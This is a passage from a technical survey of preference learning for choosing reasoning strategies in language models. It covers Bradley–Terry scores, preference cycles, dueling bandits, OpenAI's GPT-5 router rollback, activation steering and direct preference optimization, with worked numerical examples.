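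In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can be steered towards either view. They showed 39 people each route's summed reward and 43 people its regret, without telling them to use the number. A control group of 42 saw neither. Seeing either number moved people's choices towards the matching model and made a system learning from those choices more likely to become nearly optimal.

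In real projects nobody knows these numbers in advance, so the team also tried training. They taught ten people to judge by summed reward and ten to judge by regret. Both groups followed their instructions better than ten untrained people, but only the regret training improved the learned rewards. When the team repeated the training and then switched people to a new game, only the summed-reward training carried over. People found it harder to concentrate in the regret version, and the team suspects they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had mixed results.

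This suggests that raters need help to ignore luck when they judge strategies. A developer could run each strategy several times and show raters the success rates. But if only the success rate matters, the developer can use it directly and save the raters' time for qualities that a program can't check.

### When one score per strategy is not enough

Let B be a strategy that works backwards from the result. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. From the first two results alone, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, but A wins only 40%. When fitted to all three results, the model gives every strategy the same score, because their overall records are equal, and predicts 50% for every pair.

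The failure hardly shows in the loss, which averages 0.693 per comparison, against 0.673 for a model that predicted the true win rates. Comparing predicted and observed win rates for each pair is a better check. With 100 comparisons per pair, a cycle this strong would appear by chance only about once in 2,000 tries, according to a standard statistical test.

Cycles can arise because judges care about several qualities. Suppose the strategies rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for clarity; B, C, A for brevity; and C, A, B for rigour. A judge who prefers whichever strategy is better on two of the three qualities will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

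Cycles can also appear when an analyst pools different kinds of problems. If the same three rankings applied to arithmetic, algebra and geometry problems respectively, each strategy would win two thirds of its comparisons against the next. Flipping 20% of the labels would lower that share to 60%. In this case the scores should depend on the problem type, and a selector that reads the problem can choose the best strategy each time. It makes sense to check for pooling before trying more complicated models.

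If the cycle remains within one type of problem, a *general preference model* can represent it. Such a model estimates a win rate for every pair directly, requiring only that the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1. It needs more data than a model that scores each strategy, because eight strategies have 28 win rates to estimate but only seven score gaps.

A cycle has no best strategy, so researchers look for an *equilibrium policy*, a mixture of strategies that no other policy beats more than half the time. If each of three strategies beats the next 60% of the time, the equilibrium uses each one a third of the time. Now suppose the cycle is uneven, and A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%. With equal numbers of comparisons, B and C tie for the highest Bradley–Terry score, but the equilibrium uses A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time.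 Always using C would be a poor policy because it would lose to B in 70% of comparisons.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, extend this idea to tasks with many steps. In their setting, a preference compares what two policies do at single moments, and the policies' long-run averages decide which one wins. They prove that an equilibrium policy needs only the current situation, not the whole history, and that a computer can find one exactly in reasonable time when the task is small. For larger tasks, they give an algorithm whose error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

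They tested the algorithm on 13 simulated robot tasks of up to 2,048 steps and concluded that it learned significantly faster than an earlier method. Their evidence is that its confidence interval was above or overlapped with the earlier method's in 12 of the 13 tasks, which would also be true if many of the differences were due to chance. Only two of the tasks had cyclic preferences, and none involved human judges or language models. The case for using equilibrium policies to choose reasoning strategies is still mostly theoretical.

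Another approach is to let the judge call two episodes *incomparable*, which is different from calling them tied. Two episodes tie when nothing important separates them, but they are incomparable when one is much clearer and the other much more rigorous. Christiano and colleagues discarded such pairs. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that these pairs are informative because they show where goals conflict.

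Their model gives each episode one score per goal and predicts four labels. The chance of "first is better" grows with the total of the score differences, and the chance of "incomparable" grows with their spread. The table shows the predictions for two goals, with one possible setting of the model's constants.

| First episode's advantage in clarity and rigour | First is better | Second is better | Tie | Incomparable |
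|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and +2 | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| 0 and 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| +2 and −2 | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |

A Bradley–Terry model that used only the total would predict 50% for both of the last two rows.

The extra label makes fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more goals, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases can have a convex loss, meaning one where any low point training finds is the lowest. Training can therefore settle on a poor solution, and the possible error grows with the share of incomparable pairs. With two goals, the model can recover each goal's scores from the labels, but not which goal is which or how strongly the goals conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of goals fit the same labels, though the model can still recover the total score.

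The model assumes that raters choose "incomparable" because goals conflict, not because they are confused. Drago and colleagues illustrate it only in a small simulated grid, so nobody yet knows whether people would use the label this way. Even without the new model, a developer can record the label and look for patterns. If most incomparable pairs set speed against accuracy, the system could ask the user which matters more.

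### Raters who want different things

Raters can disagree because their judgments are noisy or because they want different things. Suppose 60% of users always prefer a program (C) and 40% always prefer prose. C then wins 60% of the pooled comparisons, which gives a score gap of 0.41. The data would look the same if every user preferred C only slightly and chose it 60% of the time. When users are split, a policy that always picks the higher-scoring strategy gives 40% of them the strategy they like less every time.

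Pooling also ignores how much people care. If C makes each person in the 60% majority better off by 1 unit and each person in the 40% minority worse off by 3, switching everyone to C changes average satisfaction by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. C still wins the vote because each comparison records which option a person prefers but not how strongly.

Pooling preferences from several groups can produce a cycle even when each group's preferences are consistent, as Colaço Carr and colleagues point out. If three equal groups of raters rank three strategies in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This result is called Condorcet's paradox, and it means that a cycle in pooled data doesn't prove that any rater was inconsistent.

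Standard ways of correcting for noise can make this problem worse. In Agnihotri and colleagues' model, a rater with unusual values looks like one who knows little about the true reward. A system that gives such raters less weight will follow mainly the majority's preferences. Adding more raters per pair won't help either, since it only measures the split more precisely.

Asking the same people about the same pairs later can help separate random error from stable disagreement. A rater who flips 20% of labels at random will repeat a verdict only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while one with a firm preference will nearly always repeat it. If the disagreement is stable, the analyst can fit separate scores for each group, or the selector can take the user's stated preference into account. This requires keeping an anonymous identifier for each rater. If the system has to serve everyone with one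 policy, someone must decide how to weigh the groups, since the comparisons don't determine the weights.

Even one person's verdicts can vary. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their labels when they believed a system would learn from them. They conclude that comparisons are more like survey answers than direct measurements of what people want.

### Choosing the next pair

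A comparison is most informative when the two strategies seem evenly matched. If the model predicts a win rate of p, one more verdict adds p(1 − p) units of information about the gap between their scores. That is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one strategy has a 90% chance of winning, so a verdict on the even pair gives almost three times as much information.

Choosing only close pairs can still waste effort, because the rater may learn a lot about one question and nothing about another. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses a method called D-optimal design to spread the questions out. The method describes each episode by a list of d features, and x is the difference between the lists of the two episodes in a pair. A matrix V records what the comparisons have covered so far, and each new pair adds xxᵀ to it. A larger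 determinant of V means a smaller region of plausible scores, so the method picks the pair that increases the determinant most.

Suppose each episode has two features: whether the AI used code and whether it checked its answer. V starts as the identity matrix, which has determinant 1. Comparing two episodes that differ only in the use of code raises the determinant to 2. Another pair of the same kind would raise it to 3, while a pair that differs only in checking would raise it to 4, so the method selects the checking pair next.

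Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also collect many pairs before asking for any labels, so that several raters can work at once. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, their full method performed best and used significantly fewer comparisons than asking about every pair. The preferences came from the task's known reward, so the test didn't include the mistakes and disagreements of real raters.

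Finding the best strategy doesn't require accurate scores for the weak ones. Agnihotri and colleagues keep a probability distribution over the rewards and over how the task behaves. In each round they draw two plausible versions of the rewards and task from it, work out the best policy for each, and ask the rater to compare an episode from each policy. If C and B have similar scores and A is far behind, most draws will favour C or B, so the rater will rarely see A. The method starts from existing comparisons and did better than earlier methods on simulated tasks and image generation.

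When an algorithm picks the pairs, raw win rates become misleading, because a strong strategy that mostly faces other strong ones may win only half its comparisons. Fitted scores account for opponents' strength but depend more heavily on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Choosing perhaps one pair in ten at random makes it easier to notice cycles and other failures of the model.

### How many comparisons are enough

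With only two strategies, a rough minimum is the number of comparisons at which the 95% margin of error around C's expected win rate just excludes an even split. That is about 12 comparisons if C's true win rate is 75%, 92 if it is 60% and 380 if it is 55%. Halving C's advantage roughly quadruples the number needed. These minimums give only about an even chance of detecting the difference, so a careful project would collect at least twice as many comparisons.

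Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, when a system must learn about d features at once, a version of their method needs on the order of κd³/ε² comparisons to find a policy within ε of the best, with high probability. Halving the permitted error ε takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes eight times as many. The factor κ grows when some comparisons are very one-sided, from 4 if all the scores are equal to about 57 if scores can differ by as much as 4.

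The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to buy 500 labels or 5,000. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the chosen features capture everything that matters. Other researchers have shown that, in the worst case, the number of comparisons needed must grow at a certain minimum rate, however cleverly the pairs are chosen. The savings in the pole-balancing test show that typical cases may be easier.

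A developer can fit the scores after each batch of comparisons and check how well they predict a separate, randomly chosen set. If the predictions have stopped improving but are still wrong in a consistent direction, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help. The cause is more likely to be a missing feature, a cycle in the preferences, or a group of raters who want something different.

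## Adapting the choice of strategy without retraining the model

Once the strategies have scores, a developer can change how often the system uses each one without changing the reasoning model. The policy adapter picks a strategy and passes it to the model as an instruction, or as a format tag like those in *ARM*. The simplest adapter is a table with one weight per strategy.

### A weight for each strategy

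The new policy should have a higher average score than the reference policy but stay close to it. One way to express this is to maximise

average score − β × KL, where KL = Σ p(s) × ln(p(s) / p_ref(s)).

Here p_ref(s) is the reference probability of strategy s, and p(s) is its new probability. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one strategy to another brings no further gain. If r(s) is the score, this means that r(s) − β × ln(p(s) / p_ref(s)) has the same value for every strategy. Solving for p(s) gives

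p(s) = p_ref(s) × exp(r(s) / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With two strategies, the update multiplies the odds of choosing C over A by exp(gap/β). C starts at 30%, so its initial odds are 30/70 = 0.43. C won 30 of 40 comparisons, so the gap is ln(30/10) = ln 3.

| β | C's odds multiplied by | C's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 43% |
| 1 | 3 | 56% |
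| 0.5 | 9 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | 99.996% |

At β = 1, with A's score set to zero, the objective is 0.33 if nothing changes and 0.47 if C rises to 56%. If C rises to 100%, the objective falls to −0.11 because the penalty for moving away from the reference policy exceeds the gain in score.

The arbitrary zero point of Bradley–Terry scores doesn't affect the probabilities, because Z cancels any constant added to every score. The gaps between scores do affect them. If a developer keeps only the pairs on which three judges agree, the gap in the earlier example triples to ln 27, and C's probability at β = 1 rises to 92% instead of 56%. A strategy with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its score, so the developer has to give a new strategy some starting weight.

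### Letting uncertainty limit the change

The rule treats the score gap as exact, but with 40 comparisons its 95% interval runs from 0.38 to 1.81. At β = 1, C's probability would be 39% at the low end of that interval and 72% at the high end. At β = 0.1, it would be 95% even at the low end, so a small β makes the choice nearly certain on modest evidence.

One remedy is to shrink the measured gap more when its standard error is larger. If the developer expects true gaps to average zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate is roughly the measured gap divided by 1 + (standard error)². After 30 wins in 40 comparisons, the gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.97, and C rises to 53% at β = 1. Three wins in four comparisons give the same measured gap, but it shrinks to 0.47, and C rises only to 41%.

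A more cautious developer could use the end of the interval nearest to zero, and change nothing if the interval includes zero. Four comparisons would then have no effect. This makes sense for a policy that will run for months without new data. If the system will keep collecting comparisons, too much caution can stop it from trying the strategies it has the least data on.

### A selector that reads the problem

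A single table gives every problem the same mixture of strategies. Suppose that C won 27 of 30 comparisons on problems with awkward numbers, but only three of the other 10, which were on problems with a confusing story. The total is still 30 wins in 40, so the table raises C to 56% on both kinds of problem. With a separate score for each kind, C rises to 79% on awkward numbers and falls to 16% on confusing stories.

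A *selector* does this without a fixed list of problem types. It converts the problem into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and uses it to predict a score for each strategy. The reweighting rule then uses this score, r(x, s), in place of r(s). *AdaReasoner* is a selector of this type that chooses settings for a fixed GPT-4o, but it learns from reference answers instead of comparisons.

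Splitting the data leaves fewer comparisons for each type of problem. Ten comparisons are too few to show that A is better on confusing stories, since the 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.20 to 0.51. A selector can use evidence from similar problems, but this helps only if its embedding groups problems that suit the same strategy.

### Learning while choosing

The methods described so far collect comparisons first and then produce a new policy. A *bandit* algorithm does both together. Its options are called arms, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes how the algorithm repeatedly picks an arm, gets a noisy result, and has to balance trying uncertain arms against using those that have done well. Developers already use bandits to choose models,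 prompts and tools.

In a *contextual* bandit, the choice depends on the problem. In a *dueling* bandit, the algorithm picks two arms and learns only which one the judge preferred. Together, they give a procedure for choosing strategies:

1. Read the problem and compute its embedding.
2. Choose two strategies, using the current scores and the uncertainty about them.
3. Run an episode with each.
4. Ask the user or another judge which episode is better, and record the answer.
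5. Update the scores, then move on to the next problem.

The usual measure of success is regret, which here means the total loss compared with always choosing the best strategy. If r*(x, s) is the true value of strategy s on problem x, the regret over T problems is

regret = Σ [r*(x, best) − (r*(x, first) + r*(x, second)) / 2].

Suppose C solves a problem 80% of the time and A 50%. Running one of each adds 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15 to the regret, where 0.65 is the average of their success rates. Running A twice adds 0.30, and running C twice adds nothing. A good algorithm makes fewer mistakes over time, so its total regret rises steeply at first and then flattens out.

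This measure can overstate the loss to a user who sees both answers. If the two strategies succeed independently, at least one answer is right 90% of the time, which is better than C alone. But the user benefits only if they recognise which answer is right.

### A test on choosing models

*LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies this procedure to choosing among language models. The mathematics is the same when the arms are strategies instead of models.

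The algorithm, Feel-Good Thompson Sampling, assumes that a model's value on a query is a weighted sum of features, which combine the query's embedding with a description of the model. For each query, it draws two sets of weights at random instead of using a single best estimate, favouring weights that agree with past preferences. It then picks the model with the highest score under each set. Both models answer, and the algorithm adds the preference between their answers to its history. The "feel-good" term also favours optimistic weights, under which some model would beat the earlier choices. An existing proof shows that total regret grows roughly with d√T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of queries. Quadrupling the number of queries therefore only doubles the total regret, which halves the average regret per query.

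The proof assumes perfect features, and the quality of the features also mattered in practice. When the team described the language models using a general-purpose OpenAI embedding, regret kept rising at almost the same rate, which means the algorithm hardly learned. They therefore trained smaller embedding models to group queries by subject, and described each language model by the kinds of query it handles well.

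The main test used RouterBench, a collection of over 405,000 stored answers from 11 models on seven benchmarks. The trained embeddings led to lower regret than the untrained versions, and the best of them also beat OpenAI's. Describing each model only by the benchmarks on which it ranked in the top three worked better than using all seven. In another test, the team hid one benchmark until partway through, and the trained embeddings still did better.

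The second dataset, MixInstruct, has no subject labels. It contains 110,000 instructions, with answers from 11 open models and ChatGPT's comparison of every pair of answers. No model came first on more than about 21% of the examples, so always using one model would usually miss the best answer. The team described each model by the average embedding of the queries it was best at, which again gave lower regret than using OpenAI's embedding. A developer could describe strategy C in the same way, by the average embedding of the problems on which it won.

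These results come from simulations with no live users. On RouterBench, the program generated preferences from each model's stored performance, and the model descriptions included performance and cost on all the benchmarks. The algorithm therefore started with much of the information it was supposed to discover, except in the test with a hidden benchmark. Chiang and colleagues report regret curves averaged over five runs, which show that the method can learn from comparisons but not how much real users would gain.

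### When a strategy disappears from the data

A system that always picks the strategy with the highest score can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose C would win 75% of comparisons with A in the long run, but the system makes only four comparisons and then uses the winner. C loses at least three of the four about 5% of the time. If that happens, the system runs only A from then on and gets no new evidence about C that could correct the mistake.

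Strong reweighting has nearly the same effect. At β = 0.1 in the running example, A appears in only about one episode in 25,000. If a new version of the model becomes much better at arithmetic in prose, the data will contain almost no evidence of it.

Exploration prevents this by sometimes choosing a strategy that doesn't look best. The simplest method is to give each strategy a minimum share of the episodes. If A gets 5% of them and solves 50% of problems where C solves 80%, the success rate falls from 80% to 78.5%. This loss continues even after the evidence against A is overwhelming.

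Thompson sampling is a better method because it explores less as evidence accumulates. Its random draws rank A above C about 17% of the time after C has won three of four comparisons, but only about 0.1% of the time after C has won 30 of 40.

Another option is to add a bonus for uncertainty to each score. Poon, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution*, do this in a system that runs one model at a time and asks the user for a yes or no. If the answer is no, the system chooses a model for another attempt, which can build on the earlier ones. In the simplest case, with no information about the problem, an arm's index is

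index = successes / (n + 1) + α / √(n + 1),

where n is the number of times the system has used the arm and α sets the strength of the bonus. Let α = 1, and suppose C has succeeded in 70 of 99 runs and A in two of three. C's index is 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80, and A's is 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, so A runs next. If A then fails twice, its index drops to 0.74 and the system returns to C.

When there are many strategies, it makes sense to drop the clearly weaker ones. *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng et al., 2026) drops an option only when the top of its confidence interval is below the bottom of another option's. Suppose C's score is between 0.7 and 1.5, B's is between −0.1 and 1.3, and A's is between −0.9 and −0.1. A is dropped because its whole interval is below C's, but B stays because it could still be better than C. *Duel-Evolve* uses this rule to search among answers to a single problem, with the same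 language model writing and comparing them. It reached 94% on a mathematics test, 20 percentage points above the best alternative. What it learns about one problem's answers doesn't carry over to the next, so the result is better evidence for using the rule to allocate comparisons than for learning to choose strategies.

None of these methods fully handles a change in the model. Chiang and colleagues' algorithm gives old and new preferences equal weight, so a thousand comparisons from an old version could outweigh the first hundred from a new one. After an update, older comparisons should count for less, and dropped strategies need another trial.

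### Two episodes for one label

A dueling bandit runs two episodes to get one preference. In the competition test from *ARM*, a duel between long reasoning and code would use an average of 5,951 tokens, over three times as many as code alone, not counting the judge. Detecting a 60% win rate would take at least 92 comparisons, or about 550,000 tokens.

A system doesn't have to compare two strategies on every problem. If it normally uses code and also runs long reasoning on one problem in ten, its average compute use rises by 23%. It can also skip the second episode when both random draws pick the same strategy. In the running example, the draws differ about 28% of the time after four comparisons and 0.3% of the time after 40, so the extra compute nearly disappears.

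Running both episodes uses more tokens, and if they run at the same time, the user waits for the slower one. An agent that sends emails or makes payments can't safely run both unless at least one of them runs in a test environment.

The yes-or-no feedback of Poon and colleagues needs only one episode per label, but it relies on absolute judgments, whose inconsistency comparisons were meant to avoid. When a program can check the answer, single episodes are probably better. When quality is a matter of judgment, a developer could save duels for the problems where the selector's uncertainty is highest.

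### What happened to the GPT-5 router

RouteLLM, the router described earlier, learned from votes that people had already cast. With GPT-5, OpenAI tried training a router continuously and on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sent each request either to a fast model or to one that reasons for longer, based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. The router kept learning from when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and measured correctness.

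Only the second signal is a preference as this method uses the term. If many users switch away from slow answers, a router trained on those switches may learn to use the fast model even on problems that need the slower one.

The router was unpopular from the start. Five days after OpenAI published the system card, Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported on the reaction, though the article also suggested that routing might be the future of AI. OpenAI then removed automatic switching in stages, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record:

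- In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Auto still routed each request.
- On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. They got the fast model by default and could still select reasoning themselves.
- In March 2026, automatic switching for paying users moved into a settings menu.
- On September 14, 2026, OpenAI retired it for subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans, except for switches made for safety reasons.

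By the end of October 2026, Plus and Pro users used a slider to choose how much ChatGPT thought. Business customers still had a setting that let ChatGPT add thinking automatically, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains.

OpenAI said it made the December change to "maximize choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented it as a way to save money, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* pointed to users who expect faster answers to be better. The release notes offer some support for The Decoder's explanation. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened two thinking settings after observing that users preferred faster responses.

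The announcements include no figures on how well the router chose, so its removal doesn't show that learning from preferences failed. Even an accurate router can be removed because of cost, users' impatience or their wish to decide for themselves. Recording waiting time separately from quality would help developers of a selector avoid treating a preference for speed as evidence of a strategy's quality.

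### Steering the model's activations

Unlike tables and selectors, which act before the model starts, another kind of adapter acts while the model is reasoning. It changes the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, but not its weights. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, September 2026) introduced one such method, PAIR, which learns from pairs of successful and failed trajectories.

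The team sampled 32 trajectories for each question and used the known answer to sort them into successes and failures. They split each trajectory into steps at markers such as "Step 2" or "First", and averaged the activations of the last four tokens in each step. Because trajectories have different numbers of steps, the team matched steps across trajectories by assigning each step to a phase based on its relative position. With five phases, the steps of a three-step solution go into phases 1, 3 and 5.

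PAIR then compares successes with failures on the same question and in the same phase. For each phase, it fits a score s(h) to the activations h using the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(s(h from success) − s(h from failure)), plus a penalty on large weights. The fitted weights define a direction in activation space from typical failures towards typical successes.

During a new episode, PAIR adds some of this direction to the activations:

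new activations = old activations + λ × direction,

λ = the smaller of λ_max and α × max(0, τ − score).

The reference level τ comes from successful trajectories. If τ is 2, α is 0.5 and the current score is 0.8, then λ is 0.6, provided this is below the cap λ_max. If the score is above 2, nothing changes.

Comparing trajectories on the same question was important. The team trained an ordinary predictor of success on activations from early in the reasoning. Across different questions, it ranked a random success above a random failure 66–72% of the time on average, depending on the benchmark. Within a single question, this fell to 51–55%, barely better than guessing, because the predictor had mostly learned which questions were easy. A strategy selector trained on pooled successes and failures could make the same mistake, crediting whichever strategy was used on easier problems.

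The team tested steering on one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, which correspond to 150 questions on each mathematics test and 75 on the logic test.

| Test | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with PAIR | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 79.3% | 84.6% | 12 | 4 |
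| MATH (competition problems) | 42.0% | 47.3% | 11 | 3 |
| Logical deduction | 74.6% | 76.0% | 11 | 10 |

On the two mathematics tests combined, steering corrected 23 answers and made seven correct ones wrong. If steering had no effect, a split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 190 tries. On the logic test, steering changed many answers in both directions, for a net gain of one question.

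Most of the benefit came from steering the start of the reasoning. Steering only the first phase gave the same accuracy as the full method on MATH and logical deduction, and answered two fewer questions correctly on GSM8K. Steering only the last phase never improved accuracy. This fits the idea that early decisions, including the choice of approach, affect everything that follows. But He and colleagues did not check whether the steered model used different strategies, so it may have used the same ones more carefully.

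PAIR also takes its preferences from an answer checker, not from people or a judge. A developer could replace "successful" and "failed" with "preferred" and "rejected", or build the pairs from C and A episodes to get a direction that makes the model more likely to write a program. The team tested neither option. Both would require access to the model's activations, so they wouldn't work with models available only through a company's interface. A table or a selector needs only the ability to send a different instruction.

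## Training the model directly on preferred and rejected episodes

A developer with access to a model's weights can also train the model to favour the preferred episodes. The usual method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It needs no separate reward model and no new episodes during training. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than reinforcement learning with a reward model, and did at least as well on summaries and short dialogues. Those tests didn't include long reasoning, where DPO works less well.

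### From the reweighting rule to a loss

The reweighting rule turns a score into a probability, p = p_ref × exp(r/β) / Z. DPO uses the same rule in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the score of an episode y gives

r(y) = β × ln(p(y) / p_ref(y)) + β × ln Z.

Z is a sum over every episode the model could write, so nobody can calculate it. But it is the same for two episodes on the same problem, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

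loss = −log σ(β × ln(p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred)) − β × ln(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected))).

Each of the two terms inside σ is an *implicit reward*. It is positive if the model has become more likely to write that episode since training began, and negative if less likely.

Suppose the model starts each episode with a tag naming its strategy, and the developer trains only the tag. The model picks strategy C 30% of the time and strategy A 70%, β is 1, and the C episode is preferred in a pair with an A episode. Both implicit rewards start at zero, so each episode has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.693. The update to C's log-odds is the learning rate times β times the predicted probability that the rejected episode would be preferred. With a learning rate of 1, the update is 0.5, which raises C's log-odds from −0.85 to −0.35 and its share to 41%, and lowers the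 loss to 0.474. A second update on the same pair is only 0.38 and raises C's share to 51%. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model's text can degenerate if updates aren't weighted by this predicted probability.

If C wins three quarters of the comparisons, the upward and downward steps balance when its share reaches 56%. The table of weights gave the same share at β = 1. If C wins every comparison, nothing balances the upward steps, and its share keeps rising until the developer stops training.

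DPO works best on episodes that the model generated. When the episodes come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues first train the model on the preferred ones and use the resulting model as the reference policy.

### Training a small set of added weights

Updating every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory. With a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), the original weights stay fixed and only a small addition to them is trained. In place of a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. W contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. The adapter's *rank* here is 16, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes.

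B starts at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model's behavior at first. Switching the adapter off restores the reference policy, so DPO doesn't need a second copy of the model in memory.

An adapter should be enough when the model can already carry out every strategy and only needs to choose differently, especially if there are only a few thousand pairs. It is less likely to be enough for teaching a strategy the model has never used. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) and *Reasoning Paths Optimization* (Chia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) both used LoRA adapters on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which shows that LoRA can work for preference training but not where it stops working. A developer can train adapters of two ranks and keep the smaller one if the model chooses strategies equally well with either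 on new problems.

### One verdict for thousands of tokens

The log-probability of an episode is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single verdict pushes up the probability of every token in the preferred episode and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected one. Each token gets the same weight, whether it named the strategy, caused the decisive mistake or repeated part of the question.

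Small changes in token probabilities also add up over a long episode. Suppose the rejected episode has 4,130 tokens, the average for long reasoning in the competition test from *ARM*, and training makes each token 1% less likely. With β at 0.1, that alone cuts the loss from 0.693 to 0.016. A reader might notice no difference in the model's reasoning, and its choice of strategy might not have changed.

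Chia and colleagues suspected that this is why preference training often does little for reasoning, or even harms it. Their method starts with a correct solution and samples up to ten continuations from each step, until it has one that reaches the right answer and one that doesn't. The loss ignores the steps the two continuations share. Compared with the best of the alternatives, which included ordinary DPO, the method improved accuracy by 2.5–3.1% on GSM8K and 2.4–4.3% on science and mathematics exam questions, but by less than 1% on competition mathematics.

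Agents' trajectories rarely share their early steps, so *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) matches steps by similarity. Two steps match well if the agent takes the same action with the same tool and its notes at those points overlap. The method applies a DPO loss to each matched pair as well as to the whole trajectories. Trained on whole trajectories alone, an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model scored 21.3% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and solved 9 of 30 competition problems. Adding matched steps raised the results to 36.2% and 13 problems. Giving more weight to pairs that were hard for the model raised them further, to 41.7% and 15.

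The labels for these steps still come from the final result, so if the losing agent made the better search but later misread a page, the method trains the agent to avoid that search.

When only the choice of strategy has to change, a developer can apply the loss only to the tag or the written plan. This keeps the thousands of tokens that carry out the strategy from outweighing the few that express the choice.

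### When the preferred episode becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even if the preferred episode becomes less likely. Suppose the model also knows strategy B (working backwards), but in every pair the preferred episode uses C and the rejected one uses A. The table shows two possible outcomes at β = 1. The last column adds −ln p(C) to the loss, a term that shrinks as C becomes more likely.

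| | Share of A | Share of C | Share of B | DPO loss | Loss with extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.69 | 1.90 |
| C becomes rarer | 2% | 20% | 78% | 0.05 | 1.66 |
| C becomes more common | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.66 |

The DPO loss is lowest in the second row, where the model uses the preferred strategy less than before and mostly uses one that nobody judged. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the general point that DPO guarantees only that the preferred output becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Any probability these two outputs lose can shift to others, particularly those that were already likely.

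The loss does not guarantee that the whole policy stays close to the reference, even though the KL penalty is meant to keep it there. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss also follows from a weaker penalty that covers only the episodes in the data. Under that penalty, the best policy cuts the probability of every recorded episode to at most 37% (1/e) of its original value, provided that some unrecorded episode scores at least as high.

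The reason training can lower the probability of preferred answers in practice is less settled. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on an isolated pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and lowered that of the rejected one, as intended. With more data, updates on answers with similar meanings affected one another, which could make a preferred answer less likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including the initial model, its limited capacity and pairs whose two answers are too alike. If similarity is the main cause, pairs whose answers use the same strategy are at greater risk than pairs whose answers use different ones.

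*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm is steepest near zero, so halving a rejected answer's probability from 2% to 1% changes the loss as much as doubling a preferred answer's probability from 30% to 60%.

*ACPO* (2026) measured implicit rewards during the training of models that work with images and text. The reward of the preferred answers rose at first and then fell to about 2, while that of the rejected answers dropped to about −25. The positive reward means the preferred answers were still more likely than before training, but over 90% of the gap between the two rewards came from suppressing the rejected answers. The danger is greater for reasoning, because most alternatives to a correct solution are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

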